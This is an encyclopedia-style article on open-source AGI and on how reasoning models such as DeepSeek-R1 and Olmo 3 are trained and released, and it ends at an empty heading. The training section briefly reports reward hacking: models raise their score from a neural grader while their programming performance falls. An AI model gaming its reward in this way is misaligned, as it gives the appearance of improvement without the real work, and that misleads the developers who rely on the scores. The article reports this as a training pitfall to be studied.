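# Open-source AGI: releasing frontier reasoning models together with their training recipes

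## What is released, and what "open-source AGI" means

"Open-source AGI" is the proposal that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive work, should be free for anyone to download, run and alter, as the Linux operating system is. The proposal became less hypothetical when companies began giving away language models that rank near the best in the world. Most of these companies are Chinese. A smaller group of laboratories also publishes the data and code behind its models. Supporters argue that open release restores competition, spreads power and lets outside scientists do their work. Critics argue that it permanently gives anyone access to dangerous abilities.

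People use both "open source" and "AGI" loosely. Programmers would not consider most models called "open source" to be open source, and people who want AGI to be open often mean different things by "AGI".

### Weights, reasoning models and the frontier

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training is the long and expensive process that sets the weights to useful values. After that, anyone who has the weights and the program can run the model without paying to train it. *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history by the software consultancy Scott Logic, says that using a model costs many orders of magnitude less than training it.

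The we files vary greatly in size. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese company's flagship has 2.8 trillion weights. It uses about 104 billion of them for each token, because its mixture-of-experts design routes each token through a small part of the network. Even at half a byte per weight, which is strong compression, the file is 1.4 terabytes, and holding it in memory takes eighteen 80-gigabyte chips. OpenAI's gpt-oss, published in two sizes in August 2025, is much smaller. The larger version fits on one such chip and the smaller on a laptop, according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*.

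A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train it to do this mainly with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that produce good answers. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 on reasoning benchmarks with DeepSeek-R1, and published the weights alongside its app and a technical report. Since then, arguments about open release have mostly concerned reasoning models.

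A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, so models don't keep the label for long. Some open-weight models now qualify. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for each of three other closed flagships. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) called this the first time a model whose weights were due for release had scored so high relative to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days between a closed model first reaching a given score and the public release of weights for an open model with the same score. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the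 figures measure only the lag behind the public frontier.

### The ladder of openness

At the least open level, the developer offers access only through a service, as with Claude and OpenAI's GPT flagships. The user sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, but never receives the weights. The developer can therefore keep logs, refuse requests, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model at any time.

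The next level of release is open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters, or weights, are publicly available for download. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on private machines without being monitored, study its inner workings, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 was an early example. DeepSeek had trained it to follow Chinese content rules, so it refused questions about Tiananmen Square, and the American search company Perplexity reduced that bias by fine-tuning the weights. A customer of a closed service would have needed the provider's help to do this. Tse and colleagues also observe that a developer can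 release a closed model's weights at any later date but cannot undo the release.

At the next level of openness, the developer releases the weights with a technical report on how it made the model. These reports range from near-tutorials to marketing. DeepSeek's report on R1 explained the training method in enough detail for others to imitate, though DeepSeek did not release the training data. According to Goldman, OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss confirmed that the model was a mixture of experts but did not describe how it routes tokens among them. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components, which let it release a useful model without revealing what it knew. The levels are not strictly cumulative, because a developer can publish a detailed report without releasing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi 1.5 in the same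 month that R1 appeared, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*.

The most open kind of release, called fully open, includes the weights, the training data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use checkpoints to find out when an ability appeared, or to restart training partway through with different data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, from the research collective EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the non-profit Ai2, among the fully open families. Lambert helped to build OLMo. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is a reasoning model. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron models are not quite fully open, because Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all of it.

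Writers use these terms differently. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) counts a model as "fully open" if it has a recognised open-source licence, whether or not its training data is released. The meaning of "recipe" also varies. When the American start-up Reflection AI released the weights of its model Beam in October 2026, it included "training recipes". Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, explains that these are code templates for fine-tuning Beam. They help companies adapt the model but are of little use for reproducing it from scratch.

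### Two standards, and where a typical release lands

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. A system qualifies if people may use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition requires more than the weights because nobody can study or modify a model properly from the weights alone.

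The data clause was the most disputed part of the definition. OSI accepts a full description in place of data that cannot lawfully be shared, such as medical records. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy thought this conceded too much, since people cannot really study or rebuild a system without its data. Meta objected from the opposite side, saying that no single definition of open-source AI exists. Meta had a stake in the outcome, since its Llama 2 was among the models that failed when OSI tested the draft. Pythia and OLMo passed.

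The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which Matt White and colleagues published in 2024, grades models by which components their developers release. For the lowest grade, "Open Model", a developer publishes the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and its data. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training, running and testing the model. "Open Science" adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and the intermediate checkpoints, and so corresponds to a fully open release. Every component needs a suitable licence. Openness is a spectrum in this framework but pass-or-fail under OSI's definition, although Tse and colleagues write that both organisations treat it as a spectrum.

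A developer can satisfy OSI but miss the framework's top grade by describing its data fully without publishing them. This hardly matters at the frontier, because the big releases do not meet OSI's data requirement either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that OSI requires. (The ten criteria printed beside this finding are from OSI's older definition for software, while the data requirement is from its 2024 definition.) A typical "open-source" frontier model therefore reaches the second or third rung of the ladder, open weights with or without a decent report, and fails OSI's test. On the Linux Foundation's scale it comes close to "Open Model", but may miss even that because it lacks a proper description of its data or because of its licence.

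Licences come in two kinds. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the model as long as they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek's models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen and gpt-oss have permissive licences. A conditional licence allows most of the same things but adds conditions. Some developers require companies above a certain revenue to sign a separate agreement, as Moonshot does for Kimi K3. Some require products to display their brand, as Meta did when it made products built on Llama 4 carry the words "Built with Llama". Others forbid certain uses, and in its terms for the first three generations of Gemma, Google reserved the right to restrict use remotely. Lambert does not count conditional licences as open source, and notes that few of their terms have come before a court.

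A permissive licence does not mean that a release is very open. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 but kept secret nearly everything about how it was made. Developers also change licences between releases. Google moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4, while Z.ai went the other way, releasing GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and GLM-5.3 under its own.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that passes every exam but needs a person to guide it through a week of work would not meet this definition.

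In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale. They rate a general system by how its performance over a wide range of non-physical tasks compares with that of people:

- emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- competent: at least the median skilled adult
- expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
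- virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- superhuman: better than everyone

They score autonomy separately, arguing that how much freedom people give a system is a deployment choice and doesn't measure its ability.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar with "Minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human cognition, including the achievements of exceptional people.

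Whether open-source AGI already exists depends on which of these definitions is used. Morris and colleagues classed Llama 2, whose weights Meta published in July 2023, as "emerging" AGI, alongside ChatGPT. On DeepMind's scale, open-weight AGI of the lowest grade has therefore existed for more than three years. But almost everyone who argues about open-source AGI means something close to Legg's definition or the charter's, and no developer, open or closed, has yet shown a system that does most economically valuable work on its own.

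### Who has promised to open it

The idea of open-source AGI is older than large language models. In 2008 Ben Goertzel and collaborators started OpenCog, a project in which volunteers would write the software for an AGI in public, as programmers had written Linux. It never came near its goal, but it established one meaning of "open-source AGI", which is an AGI whose software is developed in public.

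OpenAI gave the idea money and fame. Its founders, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit with about $1 billion in pledges because they worried that a single profit-driven company, Google in particular, would get to AGI first. In its founding statement, which referred to "human-level AI", OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code and would share any patents with the world. It also said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI promised to publish research but did not promise to publish the weights of a finished AGI, and its incorporation papers said only that it would seek to open-source technology "when applicable". By GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI was publishing neither weights nor code for its main models.

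In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta intended to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly, and make it widely available". The word "responsibly" allowed for limits, and he wrote in a July 2025 letter on superintelligence that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta still released another large open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, in October 2026.

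Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that it would not turn to closed source. Liang's reasons were partly commercial: secrecy does not protect a lead for long in a fast-moving field, and a company's real asset is a team that has learned how to do the work. Liang also described publishing as a matter of culture and said it earns respect and attracts talent. Z.ai, in its joint framework with Concordia AI, describes itself as one of the world's early enterprises dedicated to AGI. It has released its GLM models steadily, but that description does not commit it to releasing an AGI openly.

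The most explicit current promise comes from Reflection AI, which says the defining project of our time is "to build superintelligence and make it accessible ...". In *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, its October 2025 announcement of a $2 billion funding round, the company warned that a handful of closed laboratories would otherwise lock everyone else out. "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open," its chief executive, Misha Laskin, said at Beam's unveiling (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). But Laskin had told TechCrunch in 2025 that Reflection would publish weights and largely keep its datasets and full training pipelines private, which would let others own a copy of a model but not reproduce it.

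### Three meanings of the phrase

These promises point at different projects, and much of the quarrel over open-source AGI comes from treating them as one.

"Open-source AGI" can mean publishing the weights of a finished AGI. This is the most natural reading of Zuckerberg's 2024 sentence, and the prospect that most alarms critics. No existing release qualifies, unless DeepMind's lowest grade of AGI counts. The closest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring open-weight model in Raschka's comparison in early December 2026. People who received an AGI's weights could use and modify it, but could not build another from scratch. That limit might not last long, because anyone running a system that can do AI research could use it to develop a successor.

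"Open-source AGI" may instead mean publishing what is needed to build an AGI: the data, code, settings and order of steps. Existing releases fit this only on a small scale, because nobody knows whether today's recipes lead to AGI, and the complete recipes are for weaker models. Olmo 3 has one, as does Open-Reasoner-Zero, a small February 2025 imitation of DeepSeek-R1's method whose training code, data and weights are all public. INTELLECT-3, from the American company Prime Intellect, comes with what the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* calls the complete training recipe, but that recipe starts from Z.ai's base model GLM-4.5-Air, so it omits the first and most expensive stage of training. DeepSeek-R1 fits partly, because of its report. Beam does not, despite its "recipes". Following a recipe also takes hardware, and Reflection trained Beam for two months on several thousand high-end graphics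 chips.

The oldest meaning of "open-source AGI" is building AGI in the open, with outsiders taking part while the work is going on. OpenCog was an attempt at this. The clearest case among language models is BLOOM, which more than a thousand volunteer researchers trained together in 2022, before reasoning models. Marin, which began at Stanford, is a current example. Its researchers post each experiment publicly before they run it, including the ones that fail. None of the famous open-weight releases fits this meaning, because DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and Reflection all develop their models in private and publish the result. At most, one company builds on weights that another has released, as Prime Intellect did with Z.ai's.

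### Main releases, January 2025 to December 2026

Developers often announce an open-weight model days or weeks before anyone can download it, and Mozilla's ranking of models has a separate category for weights that developers have promised but not released. The dates below are when the weights became available. Dates given only as a month come from Lambert's timeline.

- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek-R1, with a technical report and a permissive licence.
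- **April 2025:** Alibaba's Qwen3 family.
- **July 2025:** Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5.
- **5 August 2025:** gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019.
- **November 2025:** Olmo 3, the fully open reasoning model from Ai2.
- **February 2026:** GLM-5.
- **24 April 2026:** DeepSeek V4-Pro, going by a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*.
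- **June 2026:** GLM-5.2.
- **July 2026:** Kimi K3. Demand was so heavy that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch, as Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported while the weights were still on their way.
- **August or September 2026:** GLM-5.3. Lambert has August, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, has 4 September.
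- **15 October 2026:** Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, found it behind the top Chinese models on a common test of command-line work, going by the companies' own scores.
- **16 October 2026:** Reflection's Beam, with 501 billion weights, under Apache 2.0.
- **29 October 2026:** Mistral Large 4, from France, with a trillion weights. Mistral had spent three extra weeks training it to improve its coding and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.
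- **4 November 2026:** Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had promised the weights by that date when it launched the model on 23 October, and it kept its word.
- **1 December 2026:** Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka ranks first among American open-weight models, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, has since announced MiniMax-M4 as an open-weight model with 2.74 trillion weights, according to Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (4 December 2026). That report covers only the announcement, so Ergo is the latest entry whose weights have a confirmed release date.

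## How reasoning models are trained, and what a published recipe lets others do

Developers train a reasoning model in stages. They begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check, and fine-tune it on selected examples to make its answers clear and useful. Many developers also train smaller models on the large model's output, which is called distillation. The order varies, and some developers repeat stages.

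Much of what outsiders know about the later stages comes from DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues described the method in a January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which they later revised. *Nature* published a version that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement that gives settings, data counts and costs.

### Pretraining

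In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model. At each position, the training program adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the text becomes slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained this base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books.

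A rule of thumb gives the amount of computation: six operations for each active weight and each token. Using a weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change it takes about four more. Only active weights count, because the rest do nothing for that token. For DeepSeek-V3 the sum is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The published price is consistent with this. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) quote $5.576 million for training V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for about 2.8 million chip-hours, so each chip would have performed some 330 trillion operations per second, a believable rate for an H800. The same rule gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations for the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a third of V3's total.

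Many developers now add a midtraining stage, in which they continue pretraining on a smaller and better selection of text. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and instructions, and deliberately included worked reasoning. DeepSeek's web text for V3-Base also contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some pages included answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek did not set out to include worked reasoning. A base model may therefore have seen a lot of step-by-step reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

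### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Researchers call the next stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The developer collects problems with checkable answers, lets the model attempt them, and trains it to make successful attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the answer key, and for a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. DeepSeek's collection for R1 had 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily tell whether they were correct.

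DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group.
4. It changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

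The formula for the advantage is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero.

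Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage is +3.87 and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. The training problems therefore have to be ones the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

The full objective adds two brakes. For each answer, GRPO maximises:

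min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function removes any benefit from pushing ρ far from 1, so a single lucky answer can't change the model too much. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek used a small penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, it also set the clipping limit ε to 10, which is very loose, because a tighter limit cut off the learning signal for many tokens.

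GRPO's main attraction is that it needs fewer computing resources than the older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out, while GRPO uses the group average. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-weight model, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO but nearly caught up after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage there was mostly that it needed less memory and tuning.

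### What reinforcement learning did to R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3-Base, without showing the model any human-written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each in a marked section. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to grade the reasoning, because in long training runs models learn to get high grades from such a network without doing better work.

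Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit. Scores and answer lengths both jumped at that point.

The best-known result is on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number. In the revised paper, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about five problems to about 23. (The January preprint reported a final accuracy of 71.0%.) Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

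R1-Zero also gave longer answers as training went on, and more often checked a step or tried another approach. Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that the model developed by itself. The result shows that a system can start producing long, self-correcting solutions without anyone writing out examples for it. But the base model may have had the ability before this training, and Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

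### From R1-Zero to a usable model

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. DeepSeek made the released R1 through a longer process, starting again from V3-Base:

1. **Cold start.** It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of worked examples. R1-Zero wrote the original solutions, people rewrote some in a conversational style, and another language model rewrote more in the same way. People then checked the results.
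2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** It used GRPO again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding scores.
3. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model wrote several answers to each of many problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which it added 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks. It fine-tuned V3-Base on all 800,000.
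4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** It combined checkable problems with general requests, for which neural networks scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek used the neural scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. In an experiment with the helpfulness scorer, the reward had kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model improves its score without improving at the task. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, preference scores come last because they become usable only after earlier stages have made the reasoning solid.

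DeepSeek published scores for each stage. In the table, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and ArenaHard has a model judge the quality of chat answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| After cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
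| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

The extra stages made R1 much better at following instructions and chatting, but barely better at AIME and worse at GPQA. They also gave R1 its tendency to reason in the first person, as if thinking aloud. DeepSeek writes in the *Nature* supplement that this style mainly reflects the company's engineering and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

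### What R1 cost

DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for each H800 chip. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The figures for R1-Zero and R1 match the running times in the supplement, which are 198 hours and 80 hours on 512 chips.

This figure leaves out most of the cost of producing R1 from scratch. Pretraining V3 cost about nineteen times as much. The table also omits the cost of DeepSeek's trials on a 30-billion-weight model, which used A100 chips. DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on smaller models that failed to improve on AIME, and abandoned two other methods, one that graded each reasoning step and one based on the search technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. The figure also excludes salaries, human checking and buying the chips. It is best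 read as the cost of adding reasoning to a strong base model once a team knows how to do it.

That number still matters for open release, because a group that can download a base model avoids the multi-million-dollar stage, and with a good report it can also avoid some of the failed experiments.

### Distillation into smaller models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. In this method, called distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one's written reasoning. Distillation needs only the large model's text, so people can also distill a closed model through its ordinary service.

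DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning would work as well as training on R1's answers. It applied each method to the same base model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. The reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems.

| Test | Distilled from R1 | Direct reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
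| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 |

Distillation did better on every test and took far less computation, but this excludes the computation used to make R1, the strong model that must exist first. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is efficient but that advancing the frontier may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

The experiment also compares distillation with only one version of reinforcement learning, and the two methods can be combined. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, although it expected that doing so would improve them. Ai2 combined the methods in Olmo 3. It fine-tuned its 32-billion-weight model on synthetic reasoning, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then applied reinforcement learning. In Ai2's tests, the extended version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 80.6% on AIME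 2024, against 70.3% for DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-weight model.

The base model matters as well. DeepSeek reports that a 7-billion-weight model and a 16-billion-weight one gained little from reinforcement learning, and advises others to use large models. Yet it also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Size alone does not explain that result, so the base model's earlier training data probably matters too.

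### What DeepSeek kept back, and how others filled the gaps

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models, along with code for running them and a sample of the data. It did not release the pretraining text, the 800,000 examples, the full set of problems or the code that trained the models. Anyone could run R1 from the first day, but anyone who wanted to train a similar model had to rebuild the missing parts from a description, and several groups immediately began doing so.

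Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, started Open-R1 within days of the release to rebuild the missing data and code in public. Its volunteers and staff had R1 solve mathematics problems and published about 220,000 of them with R1's reasoning. With a later, larger collection, the project trained a 7-billion-weight model that roughly matched DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. This replaced the missing distillation data but did not reproduce R1, because the project depended on R1 to write the examples.

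In March 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a modified form of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, with its training code and about 17,000 mathematics problems. When they ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, the model scored 30 points on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same base model, and the gap shows how much a published formula can leave out. After four changes to GRPO, the model reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. One change was to discard questions whose answers in the group were all right or all wrong, since their advantages are all zero.

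A third project, s1, tested how little data is needed to train a reasoning model. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions chose 1,000 questions, collected reasoning for them from one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 56.7%. The researchers made the model work for longer by blocking it from ending its reasoning and adding the word "Wait". The resulting model is much weaker than the distilled R1 model of the same size. A thousand examples can hardly have taught the model mathematics, so they more likely taught it to use what it had already learned in pretraining.

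These projects show that R1's report was enough for capable teams to rebuild the later stages within weeks, at least for smaller models. But all three started from weights that someone else had released, and none repeated pretraining. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025), Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that R1 had been "quite influential" among researchers.

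### Releases that include everything

Ai2's Olmo 3 release covers pretraining too. Ettinger and colleagues published what they call the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and piece of data that went into the model. For pretraining, they released the 5.9-trillion-token mix that the training run drew on and the 9-trillion-token pool they selected it from. They also released the data for each later stage, the training logs, and the code for data cleaning, training and testing. Researchers with less hardware can use sample mixes of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining.

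Ai2's account of cost is also fuller than most. Training its first 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining and midtraining took about 47 of those days, including time lost to crashes. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took the other nine, partly because the team had to repeat runs with different settings. Ai2 then used 224 chips for another 21 days to extend the reinforcement learning and make Olmo 3.1 Think. The $2.75 million excludes the research that produced the recipe, which Ai2 had developed on models of 7 billion weights or fewer.

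Olmo 3.1 Think does well for its size. It scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, ahead of the 70.9% that Ai2 measured for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B, even though Olmo was trained on about a sixth as many tokens. It did worse than Qwen on knowledge-heavy tests, scoring 57.5% on GPQA to Qwen's 67.3%.

Few other organisations publish this much. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi released K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion weights, and followed it in September 2026 with K2 Horizon. In Ai2's tests, K2-V2 scored 70.3% on AIME 2025, lower than Olmo 3.1 Think, and 64.0% on GPQA, higher than Olmo 3.1 Think. Nvidia withholds some of the training data for its Nemotron models, so outsiders can study much of their training but can't repeat all of it or search all the data.

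The leading open-weight models are far larger than any of these, and Ai2's method might not work unchanged at twenty times the size. But for scientific questions, a smaller model with known training data can be more useful than a stronger one whose data outsiders can't examine.

### A question that needs the training data

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., June 2025) reports that reinforcement learning can improve a model's math score even when rewards are random, which conflicts with how most people assume it works. Shao and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving wrong answers the same chance of a reward as right ones. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing from random rewards.

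Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Researchers disagree about what that was.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* offers an explanation based on GRPO's clip function. With ε set to 0.2, the function's upper limit is 1.2 times a token's existing probability. A token at 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because the limit is above 100%. Clipping therefore restrains rare behaviour more than common behaviour, and training can reinforce what a model already tends to do even when the rewards are meaningless. Qwen2.5-Math often writes out code as part of its reasoning, which tends to help it with mathematics. On this account, random rewards made it write code more often.

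Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6% from the partial text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a newer set that appeared after its release. This pattern is hard to explain unless the older problems, or close copies of them, were in Qwen's training data.

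Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data, and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

There is strong evidence that MATH-500 leaked, but weaker evidence that the leak caused the gains. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Wu and colleagues also found that the base model did badly when questions came in a chat format, and that part of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to that format during training.

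Later work has the same problem, because Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports training on problem sets that its authors "believe" do not overlap with Qwen's data, because Alibaba's list of sources doesn't include those sets. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces memorised answers to particular layers of the network, but it identifies leaked questions indirectly, by counting a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This test assumes part of what the paper is trying to explain, since a model might also have learned to solve the question.

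With open training data, researchers could answer this directly. They could search the data for the test problems, then take a checkpoint from before midtraining and train one copy with the problems included and another without them. They could then train both with random rewards. If only the first copy improved, the leak would be the cause. Ettinger and colleagues cite the dispute as a reason for releasing Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models they trained with reinforcement learning directly from the Olmo base. They removed problems that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining data, and published the data so that others can check.

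The dispute affects more than Qwen, because many researchers tested new training methods on Qwen in 2025. A method that appeared to improve reasoning may only have made the model recall answers it had memorised. The evidence for R1 itself is better, because it solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which took place after its training. OpenAI's o1 solved 80%.

### What a detailed report adds

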